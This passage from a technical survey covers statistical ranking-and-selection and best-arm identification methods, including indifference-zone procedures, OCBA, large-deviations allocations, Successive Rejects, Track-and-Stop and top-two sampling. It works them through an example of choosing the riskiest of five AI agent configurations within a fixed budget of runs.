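√([c + ln(t + 1)](t + 1)), with c = −2 ln(2α/(k − 1)).

When outcomes are normal and a constant is adjusted for the pilot, the procedure selects the best candidate with probability at least 1 − α, no matter how small its lead, as long as no two means are equal. For other outcomes, the guarantee holds in the limit as α goes to zero. If the top two are tied, the procedure may never stop, so Fan and colleagues offer an optional rule that ends sampling once any remaining difference is likely to be within a chosen tolerance.

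They compared their procedure with KN++, a version of Kim and Nelson's that updates its variance estimates as runs arrive. Each candidate's mean was 0.5 below the previous one, every variance was 10 and the target PCS was 95%. The average total number of runs was:

| Procedure | 20 candidates | 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No indifference zone | 2,816 | 9,138 |
| KN++, δ four times the true lead | 264 | 5,164 |
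| KN++, δ equal to the true lead | 1,371 | 7,217 |
| KN++, δ one-eighth of the true lead | 14,700 | 36,280 |

When δ was four times the true lead, KN++ was correct only 70% of the time with 20 candidates and 79% with 500. In every other row, the selection was correct at least 99% of the time. So a good guess at δ saves runs, while one that is much too small requires many more. For a single pair, Fan and colleagues calculate that KN++ needs about a fifth as many runs as their own procedure when δ equals the true difference, but more runs once the difference exceeds about five times δ.

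In the running example, A leads B by exactly 0.06. An evaluator who happened to choose δ = 0.06 could expect Kim and Nelson's procedure to separate them after about 290 runs each. Without a δ, the expected number of runs is about 1,720 each, which exceeds the budget.

### A bound with fewer assumptions

All the calculations so far assume that outcomes are at least approximately normal. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, as pass/fail results do, Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for independent runs from any distribution. The chance that an average of n runs exceeds its true mean by x or more is at most exp(−2nx²), and the same bound applies to falling short by x or more.

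Eckman and Henderson use it to analyse an equal split with n runs per candidate. A bad candidate (one at least δ below the best) can finish ahead only if its own average is at least δ/2 too high or the best candidate's is at least δ/2 too low. Each of these has a probability of at most exp(−nδ²/2), so the chance that a particular bad candidate wins is at most 2exp(−nδ²/2). Setting this equal to α/k gives

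n = (2/δ²) ln(2k/α).

There are at most k − 1 bad candidates, so the chance of selecting any of them is below α. The guarantee on the probability of good selection (PGS) therefore holds for every set of means.

For the running example, n = (2/0.0036) × ln 200, which is 2,944 runs per configuration and 14,720 in total. The total is more than seven times the budget and 4.5 times Bechhofer's figure.

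Part of the excess comes from splitting the gap in half. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between two independent sample means limits the chance that a bad candidate overtakes the best to exp(−nδ²). The requirement then falls to n = ln((k − 1)/α)/δ², or 1,218 runs per configuration, which is still three times as many as the evaluator can run.

### Conclusions from a fixed budget

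An evaluator with 2,000 runs can use the same formulas in reverse, fixing n and solving for δ. With n = 400, Bechhofer's formula gives

δ = hσ√(2/n) = 2.16 × 0.5 × √(2/400) = 0.076.

Bechhofer's procedure selects a candidate within δ of the best for any set of means, as Kim and Nelson show in their 2003 tutorial. So before the first run, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the selected configuration's failure rate will be within 7.6 percentage points of the highest. The sharper Hoeffding bound gives 10.5 points without the normal approximation.

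The observed rates usually support a stronger statement. Kim and Nelson give simultaneous confidence intervals for the difference between each candidate's mean and the best of the others. Suppose the observed rates equal the true ones. A then leads B by 0.06, and the margin of error is 0.076, so A's true rate is at most 1.6 percentage points below the highest. Gupta's subset rule uses the same margin to keep every candidate whose sample mean is within 0.076 of the top one, which here means A and B. The evaluator can report with 95% confidence that one of those two is the riskiest, however close their true rates are.

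These statements hold only if the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance. Nelson warns against adding runs and reapplying a subset rule until one candidate is left, because this doesn't control the overall error.

The procedure of Fan and colleagues does allow repeated checks. They prove that, whenever the evaluator stops, the surviving candidates include the best with probability at least 1 − α. On the expected path in the running example, the procedure removes E after about 52 runs, D after 99 and C after 543. A and B remain when the budget runs out, with about 650 runs each. The evaluator again reports that one of the two is the riskiest and names the one that has failed more often. The extra runs make that choice more reliable, since the chance that B is ahead of A is about 0.7%, compared with 2.8% when all five configurations get 400 runs each.

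## Optimal computing budget allocation and its large-deviations basis

An evaluator with a fixed number of runs can try to divide them to maximize the probability of correct selection (PCS). Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA), which Chun-Hung Chen introduced in 1995, approximates the best division with a short formula. Later work used large-deviations theory, the mathematics of very unlikely averages, to find the exact best division for large budgets.

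### The formula and its derivation

Let b be the best candidate and δᵢ the gap between its mean and candidate i's. (The tolerance δ has no subscript.) The standard form of the rule comes from Chen, Lin and colleagues (2000), in *Simulation Budget Allocation for Further Enhancing the Efficiency of Ordinal Optimization*:

- Nᵢ is proportional to (σᵢ/δᵢ)² for every candidate other than b.
- N_b = σ_b √(Σ Nᵢ²/σᵢ²), where the sum runs over the candidates other than b.

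Halving a rival's gap therefore quadruples its runs relative to the other rivals, and so does doubling its standard deviation.

PCS itself is hard to calculate because b has to beat all its rivals at once. The derivation replaces the probability of incorrect selection (PICS) with Bonferroni's upper bound, the sum of each rival's separate chance of overtaking b. With normal outcomes, that sum is

Σ Φ(−δᵢ/sᵢ), where sᵢ² = σ_b²/N_b + σᵢ²/Nᵢ

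and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At the minimum, one more run must reduce the sum by the same amount λ wherever it goes, since otherwise moving a run would help. An extra run of rival i affects only one term and reduces it by about cᵢσᵢ²/Nᵢ², where cᵢ = δᵢφ(δᵢ/sᵢ)/(2sᵢ³) and φ is the normal density. An extra run of b affects every term and reduces the sum by (σ_b²/N_b²)Σcᵢ. Setting the first expression equal to λ gives cᵢ = λNᵢ²/σᵢ². Putting that into the second gives the formula for N_b.

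The formula for the rivals needs two more approximations. If b gets far more runs than any rival, sᵢ² is close to σᵢ²/Nᵢ. Taking logarithms of the rivals' condition then shows that

Nᵢδᵢ²/(2σᵢ²) + ½ ln Nᵢ + ln(σᵢ/δᵢ)

must be the same for all of them. With a large budget, the first term dwarfs the logarithms. Dropping them leaves Nᵢδᵢ²/σᵢ² equal across rivals, which is the rule.

### The running example with known failure rates

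For the five configurations, (σᵢ/δᵢ)² is 50.7 for B, 16 for C, 2.25 for D and 0.76 for E, and the leader's formula gives 57.5 for A. Scaling these numbers to total 2,000 runs gives 904 runs to A, 797 to B, 252 to C, 35 to D and 12 to E. The summed chance of a rival overtaking A falls from about 2.8% under the equal split to about 0.3%.

The second figure is too low because the normal approximation is poor at 12 runs. E overtakes A if it fails four times in its 12 runs, which has a probability of about 0.22%, whereas the normal approximation gives 0.006%. Using the binomial distribution for D's and E's failures raises the total to about 0.6%. That is still much better than the equal split, and 18 more runs of E would cut its chance of overtaking A to below 0.002%.

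Dropping the logarithms also gives D and E too few runs. Even under the normal approximation, an extra run of E would reduce the summed error about five times as much as an extra run of B. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (2023) derives a rule that doesn't assume a large budget. When the budget is small, close rivals should get a smaller share than the standard formula gives them, and distant rivals should get a larger one.

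### The sequential algorithm

The formula requires the true means and variances, so in practice the evaluator estimates them along the way:

1. Take n₀ pilot runs of every candidate.
2. Calculate the sample means and variances, and treat the candidate with the highest sample mean as b.
3. Add a batch of Δ runs to the total spent so far, and apply the formula to the new total.
4. Give each run in the batch to the candidate furthest below its target.
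5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then select the highest sample mean.

Suppose A fails in 5 of its 20 pilot runs, B in 6, C in 4, D in 2 and E in 1. B has the most failures, so it is the apparent leader. The next batch of 100 runs brings the total to 200, for which the targets are about 93 runs for B, 85 for A, 18 for C, 3 for D and 1 for E. C, D and E have already exceeded their targets, so B gets 54 of the new runs and A gets 46. Mistaking B for the leader does little harm because A is its closest competitor and the algorithm samples both heavily.

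The evaluator has to choose the pilot size n₀ and the batch size Δ. A small pilot gives poor estimates and, as with Rinott's procedure, a candidate that never fails in it gets no more runs. A large pilot uses runs on candidates that don't need them, but with five candidates the waste is small. Fifty pilot runs per candidate would give D and E only 53 more runs in total than the formula does. Small batches let the allocation respond quickly to new results, while large ones are easier to run in parallel. Whatever the value of Δ, an unlucky pilot can leave the true best candidate with hardly any further runs, and this possibility limits how fast the error of such procedures can fall.

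### The cheapest way for a rival to overtake

The derivation above assumes normally distributed outcomes. *A Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization* (Glynn and Juneja, 2004) drops that assumption and gives a general theory of how quickly PICS falls when each candidate gets a fixed share pᵢ of n runs.

The theory starts from a rate function for each candidate,

Iᵢ(x) = the maximum over θ of [θx − ln E(exp(θXᵢ))],

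where Xᵢ is the outcome of one run. The chance that m runs of candidate i average close to x is roughly exp(−m·Iᵢ(x)). The function is zero at the true mean and rises on either side, so it acts as a price for moving the average to x. For normal outcomes, Iᵢ(x) = (x − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²). Pass/fail outcomes have a different rate function and therefore somewhat different optimal shares.

For rival i to overtake b, the two sample means have to meet at some value x. The price per run of the total budget is p_b·I_b(x) + pᵢ·Iᵢ(x). Unlikely events nearly always happen in their least unlikely way, so the value of x with the lowest price determines the rate. Write Gᵢ for that lowest price. For normal outcomes,

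Gᵢ = δᵢ² / [2(σ_b²/p_b + σᵢ²/pᵢ)].

Under the equal split, the sample means of A and B are most likely to meet at about 0.268, slightly below the midpoint of the interval from 0.24 to 0.30.

PICS lies between the largest of the rivals' chances of overtaking b and k − 1 times that chance. A constant multiple does not affect an exponential rate, so the exponent of PICS is the smallest Gᵢ. This exponent measures how fast PICS falls as the budget grows, but it is a poor guide to the size of PICS at any one budget. For the equal split of 2,000 runs, exp(−nG_B) is 16%, while B's chance of overtaking A is 2.8%.

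### The two balance conditions

The best fixed shares make the smallest Gᵢ as large as possible. Glynn and Juneja show that this is a concave problem, and its solution satisfies two conditions:

- Gᵢ is the same for every rival.
- Σ I_b(xᵢ)/Iᵢ(xᵢ) = 1, where xᵢ is the cheapest meeting point for b and i.

If one rival had a larger Gᵢ than the others, moving some of its runs to them would raise the minimum. The second condition balances runs of b, which raise every Gᵢ, against runs of each rival, which raise only that rival's Gᵢ. For normal outcomes, this condition becomes (p_b/σ_b)² = Σ(pᵢ/σᵢ)², which is exactly OCBA's formula for the leader.

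OCBA satisfies the first condition only approximately. Glynn and Juneja point out that if p_b is much larger than every other share, the σ_b²/p_b term in Gᵢ is negligible, so equal values of Gᵢ mean equal values of pᵢδᵢ²/σᵢ². In the running example, A gets 904 runs and B gets 797, so the assumption is false. The last row of this table gives the exact solution to the normal conditions.

| Allocation of 2,000 runs | A | B | C | D | E | Exponent per 1,000 runs | Summed error |
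|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0.92 | 2.8% |
| OCBA | 904 | 797 | 252 | 35 | 12 | 1.95 | 0.3% |
| Largest exponent | 947 | 864 | 163 | 20 | 7 | 2.08 | 0.8% |

(The run counts are rounded, and the errors use the normal approximation.)

OCBA achieves 94% of the largest possible exponent, yet at 2,000 runs its error is less than half that of the allocation that maximises the exponent. That allocation equalises Gᵢ, which gives each of the four rivals a 0.2% chance of overtaking A. OCBA gives B a 0.26% chance and the other three about 0.05% combined. The exponent-maximising allocation doesn't have the lower error until the budget reaches about 10,600 runs, when both errors are below one in ten billion. The extra 6% of exponent therefore has no practical benefit here at budgets an AI evaluator could plausibly have.

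Peng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Static and Dynamic Optimization for Ranking and Selection*, found a similar effect by simulating ten candidates with means one unit apart, each with a standard deviation of 6. The budget shares that maximize the exponent, calculated from the true means and variances, did worse than an equal split until the budget reached about 400 runs. A sequential version that had to estimate the means and variances did best at every budget from 100 to 500 runs.

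A sequential procedure that uses estimates can outperform a fixed plan based on the true values. In a simpler test by Peng and colleagues, one candidate always scored 0, and two rivals each had a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 3. The best fixed plan splits the runs equally between the two rivals. It also did worse than the sequential procedure, probably because a fixed plan can't be adjusted when one rival's estimated mean happens to be too high. A sequential procedure can give that rival more runs and correct the error.

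Several researchers have tried to improve the theory for small budgets. In *Finite Budget Allocation Improvement in Ranking and Selection*, Shi, Peng and Tuffin (2024) approximate the probability of correct selection with a power series that accounts for more than the large-deviations exponent. *Series Expansion of Probability of Correct Selection for Improved Finite Budget Allocation* (2024) develops a similar expansion for the same purpose.

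### BOLD: balancing without solving

Solving the balance conditions again after every batch is slow, because they are a system of nonlinear equations. Chen and Ryzhov (2019), in *Balancing Optimal Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection*, noticed that it is enough to check which way the current run counts are out of balance. Their procedure, BOLD, estimates the rate functions from the sample means and chooses each run as follows:

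1. If candidates tie for the highest sample mean, run the tied candidate with the fewest runs.
2. Otherwise, calculate Σ I_b(xᵢ)/Iᵢ(xᵢ) for the current leader b. If it exceeds 1, run the leader.
3. If it doesn't, run the rival with the smallest estimated Gᵢ.

For normal outcomes, step 2 only requires comparing (N_b/σ_b)² with Σ(Nᵢ/σᵢ)². Suppose the five configurations have had 100 runs each and the observed rates equal the true ones. The leader's side is about 48,000 and the rivals' side about 439,000, so the next run goes to A. If the estimates stayed the same, A would keep getting runs until it had about 304. The next run would then go to B, whose estimated Gᵢ is the smallest.

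Chen and Ryzhov prove that the shares of runs BOLD gives each candidate converge to the optimal shares as the budget grows. BOLD has no settings to tune, whereas top-two methods sample the leader with a probability fixed in advance, often one half, and reach the optimal shares only if that probability equals the leader's optimal share. In a test with 30 candidates and 100,000 runs, BOLD closely matched the optimal shares, but the methods differed little in the quality of their final selections. BOLD was ahead with 10 to 100 runs and slightly behind two of its competitors at around 1,000.

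BOLD can be used only when the type of distribution that the outcomes follow is known. The 2023 journal version, *Balancing Optimal Large Deviations in Sequential Selection*, covers a wide range of standard distributions. *A Distribution-Free Sequential Selection Strategy* (2026) removes this requirement by estimating the rates directly from the data, if the outcomes have light tails. Failure counts and bounded scores always have light tails, but the cost of an agent's run might not.

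### Expected-improvement rules

Some procedures reach similar allocations by estimating the value of the next run. Expected improvement (EI) treats each true mean as uncertain and runs the candidate whose mean is expected to exceed the highest estimate among the others by the most. For normal outcomes with known variances, Peng and colleagues report that, in the long run, EI divides runs among the rivals in OCBA's proportions, but the leader's share of all runs tends to 100%. PICS then falls more slowly than exponentially, so an equal split gives a lower PICS when the budget is large enough.

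The related knowledge gradient rule chooses the run expected to raise the highest estimated mean the most. In the long run, it samples candidates in proportion to σᵢ/δᵢ rather than its square, using the gap to B for A. For 2,000 runs in the example, the shares would be roughly A 723, B 674, C 379, D 142 and E 82. Peng and colleagues criticise this rule for giving the leader too few runs, but at those shares the summed error is about 0.6%, the same as OCBA's when D's and E's failures are counted exactly, because the more distant rivals have enough runs to make selecting them by mistake unlikely.

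Expected improvement reaches the optimal shares with two modifications. The first, known as complete expected improvement, compares each rival with the leader's uncertain true mean instead of the current estimate of that mean. The second adds a separate test to decide when to run the leader. *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* credits Chen and Ryzhov with proving that this combination reaches the optimal shares for all candidates.

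A rule by Peng and coauthors also reaches them. For each candidate, it calculates what the smallest standardised gap between the leader and any rival would be after one more run of that candidate. It then runs the candidate for which this gap would be largest.

### Unknown variances

All these formulas use the estimated variance as if it were the true one. *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance* (Du, Ryzhov and Gao, 2025) drops this assumption for normal outcomes. It uses the Bayesian PCS, the probability, given the data, that the apparent leader is the best. In the exponent, the penalty for moving candidate i's mean to x changes from a multiple of (x − μᵢ)²/σᵢ² to a multiple of ln(1 + (x − μᵢ)²/σᵢ²). The logarithm grows much more slowly because a surprising mean is more plausible if the variance may also be larger than it looks. This makes distant rivals harder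 to rule out than the OCBA formulas imply.

The change also makes the mathematics harder. When two candidates have equal variances and equal shares and their means are more than two standard deviations apart, there are two equally likely meeting points, one nearer each mean, instead of a single most likely point halfway between them. A small change in the shares can then make the most likely point jump from one to the other. Du and colleagues prove that the optimal allocation is still unique, and they give a balancing procedure in the style of BOLD that learns it without tuning. They also confirm an earlier conjecture that expected improvement makes an OCBA-like approximation in this setting as well.

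This result matters little for pass/fail tests, because the failure rate determines the variance. It matters more for graded scores, and most when candidates' means differ by a large multiple of the noise.

### Allocations for other measures of quality

He, Chick and Chen, in *The Opportunity Cost and OCBA Selection Procedures in Ordinal Optimization*, extended OCBA to the expected opportunity cost (EOC), the average shortfall of the selected candidate. The quantity to minimise becomes approximately Σ δᵢΦ(−δᵢ/sᵢ), which weights each rival's chance of overtaking b by its gap δᵢ. These weights don't depend on the budget, so they don't change the exponent or the optimal long-run shares.

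At realistic budgets, the weights make it better to give distant rivals more runs. In the running example, the EOC is about 0.0017 for the equal split, 0.0002 for OCBA and 0.0012 for the allocation with the largest exponent. The last allocation loses most of its advantage over the equal split because it is as likely to select E as B. *A New Budget Allocation Framework for the Expected Opportunity Cost* (2017) derives a closed-form approximation of EOC for a finite budget and general distributions.

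The probability of good selection (PGS) leads to very different shares. *Rate-Optimal Budget Allocation for the Probability of Good Selection* (Kim and Eckman, 2024) starts from the fact that a bad candidate can win only by finishing ahead of every good one. Measuring one good candidate precisely is therefore enough, and the shares of the other good candidates may shrink to zero. With a tolerance of 0.08, A and B are both good, and A is easier than B to tell apart from C. The optimal allocation of 2,000 runs gives about 1,023 to A, 888 to C, 67 to D, 22 to E and none to B. The exponent is about three times the largest one for PCS, because no runs go to separating A from B.

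This allocation can easily go wrong when the evaluator must estimate the failure rates. If C does unusually badly in the pilot, it may look like a good selection that needs no more runs, so its inflated estimate is never corrected. Kim and Eckman prove that, for some problems with three candidates and some pilot sizes, a procedure that uses these estimates has a positive probability of settling on a bad candidate and keeping it however much the budget grows.

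They remedy this by mixing in a fraction ε of the PCS allocation, which gives every candidate a positive share. When the true values are known, the mixture loses at most a fraction ε of the PGS allocation's advantage in exponent over the PCS allocation. They tested the mixture on two problems with ten candidates each. In the problem where the unmixed PGS procedure had done badly, ε = 0.25 improved it considerably, and ε = 0.75 beat even the sequential PCS procedure. In the other, the unmixed procedure was already better than the PCS one, and mixing helped slightly.

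## Best-arm identification algorithms

The theory behind OCBA applies to large budgets and usually assumes normally distributed outcomes. Best-arm identification, the machine-learning version of ranking and selection, typically requires only bounded or sub-Gaussian outcomes, and many of its error bounds hold at any budget.

### Measuring how hard a problem is

In 2010, Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed two measures of hardness. Let Δᵢ be the gap between the best candidate's mean and candidate i's, and give the best candidate the same gap as its closest rival. Rank the candidates from best to worst, and write Δ₍ᵢ₎ for the gap of the one in place i. Then

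H = Σ 1/Δᵢ² and H₂ = max i/Δ₍ᵢ₎².

Separating two candidates takes on the order of 1/Δ² runs, so H sums the runs needed to settle every candidate's position. H₂ is at most H, and H is at most ln(2k) times H₂. For the five configurations, A and B each contribute 278 to H, C contributes 100, D 25 and E 16, for a total of 697. B determines H₂, which is 2/0.06² = 556.

### Successive Rejects

The same paper introduced Successive Rejects, which discards one candidate at a time on a timetable fixed in advance. With k candidates and a budget of N runs, let L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. In each phase j from 1 to k − 1:

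1. Run every surviving candidate until it has had (N − k)/(L(k + 1 − j)) runs in total, rounded up.
2. Discard the candidate with the lowest sample mean.

The procedure selects the last survivor. With five candidates and 2,000 runs, L is 1.783 and the phases end at 224, 280, 373 and 560 runs per survivor. If the procedure drops the safest configurations first, E gets 224 runs, D 280, C 373, and B and A 560 each, or 1,997 in all. The difference between the observed rates of A and B then has a standard deviation of 0.0265, and B overtakes A with probability of about 1.2%, compared with 2.8% under the equal split. The chance that A drops out in the third phase by scoring below both B and C is under 0.1%.

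Audibert and colleagues prove that the probability of incorrect selection is at most

(k(k − 1)/2) · exp(−(N − k)/(L·H₂)).

In the example, the bound is 10 × e^(−2.01), or 1.34. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative here, even though the procedure works well. The bound doesn't fall to 5% until the budget reaches about 5,250 runs.

The proof loses accuracy in two places. It first adds up, over all phases and rivals, Hoeffding's bound on the chance that a rival beats the best candidate. The sum is 16%, nearly all of it from B in the final phase, where Hoeffding's bound is 13% but the normal approximation gives 1.2%. The proof then replaces each of the ten terms with an upper limit of 13%, which raises the total to 134%.

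The paper also gives a lower bound for pass/fail outcomes with rates between p and 1 − p. For any algorithm, some ordering of the candidates makes the error at least about exp(−5N/(p(1 − p)H₂)), even if the algorithm is given the set of rates and only has to match them to the candidates. With p = 0.05, this bound is around 10⁻¹⁶⁵. Together, the two bounds show that H₂ determines how fast the error shrinks as the budget grows, up to a factor that depends on k and p. An evaluator who needs the actual error at 2,000 runs has to calculate it directly or run a simulation.

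### Sequential Halving

Discarding one candidate at a time takes hundreds of phases when there are hundreds of candidates. *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) presents Sequential Halving, which discards roughly the worse half of the remaining candidates in each round. For k candidates, it divides the budget equally among log₂ k rounds (rounded up) and splits each round's share equally among the candidates that remain.

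Five candidates require three rounds. Each candidate gets 133 runs in the first round, the top three get 222 more each in the second, and the last two get 333 more each in the third. A and B end with 688 runs each, and the chance of missing A is about 0.6% if the evaluator pools the runs from all rounds. If each decision used only the runs from its own round, that chance would be about 4%, which is worse than with the equal split.

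Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, prove that Sequential Halving also gives a bound on the probability of good selection (PGS), for every tolerance at once and without using the tolerance as an input. This matters because a guarantee of correct selection does not automatically extend to good selection when a procedure eliminates candidates. Let g(ε) be the number of candidates within ε of the best. The hardness measure for returning one of them is

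H₂(ε) = (1/g(ε/2)) · max i/Δ₍ᵢ₎², where the maximum is over i > g(ε).

With ε = 0.08, A and B are both good, and C determines the maximum. The measure is 300, compared with 556 for finding A itself.

Neither Successive Rejects nor the original Sequential Halving uses the variances, which OCBA treats as equal in importance to the squared gaps. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) develops versions of Sequential Halving for candidates with unequal variances, including one for when the variances are unknown. Both original algorithms also must be given the budget at the start. If the budget could change, an evaluator can use Anytime Sequential Halving. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) explains that this version repeats the smallest possible complete run of Sequential Halving and carries all earlier results forward.

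### UCB-E

Audibert and colleagues' other algorithm, UCB-E (upper confidence bound exploration), has no phases. It always runs the candidate with the highest value of

sample mean + √(a/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of runs candidate i has had so far. The second term favours candidates with few runs. When the budget is gone, the algorithm selects the highest sample mean.

Choosing a is difficult because the value recommended in the proof, a = (25/36)(N − k)/H, depends on the unknown gaps through H. In the example, this gives a ≈ 2, and if the observed rates matched the true ones, A would get about 1,610 runs and B only 220. With a = 4N/H, A would get about 1,075 and B 430. As a grows further, the allocation approaches an equal split. Overestimating H makes a too small, so the best candidate may get no more runs after an unlucky start, while underestimating H gives too many runs to candidates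 that are clearly worse. The proven error bound is also much weaker than the one for Successive Rejects. In the example, it doesn't drop below 1 until about 180,000 runs.

Audibert and colleagues tested both algorithms on seven pass/fail problems with 4 to 30 candidates, in which the best candidate had a success rate of one half. Using a budget of roughly H, they compared the algorithms with an equal split and with Hoeffding races, fixed-precision elimination procedures run with permitted error probabilities of 1%, 10% and 30%. Successive Rejects made substantially fewer errors than either competitor on every problem. A version of UCB-E that re-estimates the hardness whenever Successive Rejects would discard a candidate did better still on all seven, but it has no proven guarantee. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) nevertheless concludes that phase-based algorithms generally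 outperform those based on confidence bounds, both in experiments and in their guarantees. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) proved that no fixed-budget algorithm can entirely avoid a penalty for not knowing H.

### The fewest runs that fixed precision allows

The theory is more complete for fixed precision. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, consider procedures that select the best candidate with probability at least 1 − α on every problem with a single best candidate. They calculate the smallest average number of runs such a procedure can need on a given problem.

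Suppose that the true means are μ, and let λ be another set of means under which a different candidate is best. A valid procedure must usually select A under μ and must rarely select A under λ, so it has to collect enough data to tell the two apart. For pass/fail outcomes, one run of candidate i contributes evidence of

d(μᵢ, λᵢ) = μᵢ ln(μᵢ/λᵢ) + (1 − μᵢ) ln((1 − μᵢ)/(1 − λᵢ))

on average. If candidate i gets a share wᵢ of the runs, the average evidence per run is Σ wᵢd(μᵢ, λᵢ). The procedure has to guard against every λ, including the one that is hardest to distinguish from μ. Write 1/T* for the evidence per run against this hardest λ when the shares are the best possible:

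1/T* = max over w of [min over λ of Σ wᵢd(μᵢ, λᵢ)].

The average number of runs is then at least T* · d(α, 1 − α).

The λ that is hardest to rule out changes only the means of A and one rival, setting both to the average of their original means, weighted by their shares of the runs. At the best shares, all the rivals are equally hard to rule out. Glynn and Juneja's calculation is nearly the same, but with the two arguments of d swapped. The order makes no difference for normal outcomes with known variances.

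For the five configurations, T* is about 498, and the best shares are roughly 44% for A, 44% for B, 9% for C, 2% for D and 1% for E. With α = 0.05, d(α, 1 − α) is 2.65, so the minimum is about 1,320 runs on average. Kim and Nelson's procedure needed only about 920 on its expected path. It can go below this minimum because it guarantees a correct selection only when the lead is at least 0.06, so it doesn't have to rule out a smaller lead of B over A.

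### Track-and-Stop

Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, estimates the best shares and steers the run counts towards them. After t runs, it does the following:

1. Calculate the best shares as if the observed rates were the true ones.
2. If any candidates have had fewer than √t − k/2 runs, run the one with the fewest.
3. Otherwise, run the candidate furthest below its target.
4. Stop when the evidence that the leader beats each rival exceeds ln(2t(k − 1)/α), and select the leader.

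Step 2 protects a configuration whose first few results were misleading. After 2,000 runs, it will have given every configuration about 42 of them, slightly more than D's best share and about twice E's.

The evidence in step 4 is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For A and B, it is

Z = n_A · d(μ̂_A, m) + n_B · d(μ̂_B, m),

where μ̂ denotes an observed rate and m is the failure rate of the two candidates' runs combined. Suppose A and B have each had 880 of the first 2,000 runs and the observed rates equal the true ones. Z is then 4.0, which means that the data are about 56 times as likely under the observed rates as under the best-fitting rates with B at least level with A. The threshold is 12.7, so the algorithm keeps going. On the expected path, it stops at about 6,900 runs, more than five times the theoretical minimum.

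Garivier and Kaufmann prove that the average number of runs approaches the minimum as α shrinks towards zero, but 5% is evidently not small enough for the two to be close. They also suggest a lower threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/α). Their proof does not cover it, and it still seemed too cautious in simulations. With this threshold, the procedure would stop at about 2,600 runs in the example.

This stopping rule's guarantee does not depend on how the procedure allocates its runs, so an evaluator could allocate them by OCBA and use the rule to decide whether to report the result with a confidence statement.

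Garivier and Kaufmann compared Track-and-Stop with three other fixed-precision algorithms on two pass/fail problems, with α = 0.1 and 3,000 repetitions. The success rates were 0.50, 0.45, 0.43 and 0.40 in the first problem and 0.30, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 in the second. The average numbers of runs were:

| Algorithm | First problem | Second problem |
|---|---|---|
| Track-and-Stop | 4,052 | 1,406 |
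| Elimination by likelihood ratio | 4,516 | 3,078 |
| Elimination by confidence intervals | 9,590 | 3,334 |
| KL-LUCB (confidence bounds, no elimination) | 8,437 | 2,716 |

The two elimination algorithms closely resemble Paulson's procedure, although neither uses an indifference zone. The comparison did not include OCBA. In the first problem, the statistical test explains much of the difference, since changing it halves the number of runs elimination needs. In the second problem, the allocation matters more. Elimination runs all remaining alternatives equally often, whereas the optimal allocation gives 34% of the runs to the best alternative and 25% to the second best.

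*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) adapts Track-and-Stop to head-to-head comparisons of language models that cost different amounts to query.

### Top-two sampling

Track-and-Stop has to solve an optimisation problem repeatedly. In *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, Russo (2016) gets similar allocations from a much simpler rule by modifying Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of failure rates from the posterior (the prior updated with the results so far) and runs whichever candidate is riskiest in that draw. Once the leader has a 95% posterior probability of being the riskiest, Thompson sampling runs another candidate only about once in 20 runs. But the remaining uncertainty about whether the leader is riskiest is largely uncertainty about its rivals'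 failure rates, which more runs of the leader do little to reduce.

Top-two Thompson sampling therefore runs the leader, the candidate that comes out riskiest in the first draw, only with probability β, usually one half. Otherwise, it keeps drawing until a different candidate, the challenger, comes out riskiest, and runs that one. The more likely a candidate is to be the riskiest if the leader is not, the more often it becomes the challenger.

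Suppose A to E have failed 30, 24, 20, 10 and 5 times in 100 runs each. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability of being riskiest is roughly 81% for A, 16% for B and 3% for C. Thompson sampling would choose which to run next with those probabilities. Top-two sampling with β = 1/2 would instead use about 49%, 42% and 9%.

In the long run, the algorithm gives the leader a share β of the runs and divides the rest among the rivals in the best possible way for that β. Russo proves that β = 1/2 always achieves at least half of the largest possible exponent for how fast the posterior probability of a wrong answer shrinks. In the example, β = 1/2 achieves 98% of the largest exponent, and the long-run shares of 2,000 runs would be about 1,000 for A, 766 for B, 179 for C, 35 for D and 20 for E.

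Russo tested the top-two rules on five pass/fail designs with success rates from 0.1 to 0.5. They reached a given posterior confidence with fewer than half the runs that an equal split needed. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more runs than its top-two version to reach 95% confidence, and over 250% more to reach 99%.

Using the whole posterior also avoids OCBA's problem with a configuration that passes all its pilot runs. With a uniform prior, the probability that its failure rate exceeds 0.30 is still about 0.06% after 20 passes, so top-two sampling can return to it.

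Russo's theory requires a known type of distribution. *Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) extends the fixed-precision guarantees to any bounded outcomes and shows that the leader can be the candidate with the highest sample mean. The stopping rule from Track-and-Stop works here too. For normal outcomes, *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* (2017) combines this rule with a top-two version of expected improvement and proves that with β = 1/2 the number of runs is at most twice the minimum as α goes to zero.

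### How the families compare

| Procedure | Needed in advance | Guarantee | To tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive Rejects, Sequential Halving | Budget | Error bound that depends on the unknown gaps | Nothing |
| UCB-E | Budget and H | Error bound that depends on the unknown gaps | a |
| Track-and-Stop | α and the type of distribution | PCS of at least 1 − α if there is a single best candidate | Stopping threshold, in practice |
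| Top-two sampling | Prior and type of distribution | Near-optimal exponent; PCS of at least 1 − α with a suitable stopping rule | β |
| OCBA | Budget | None at a finite budget | Pilot and batch sizes |
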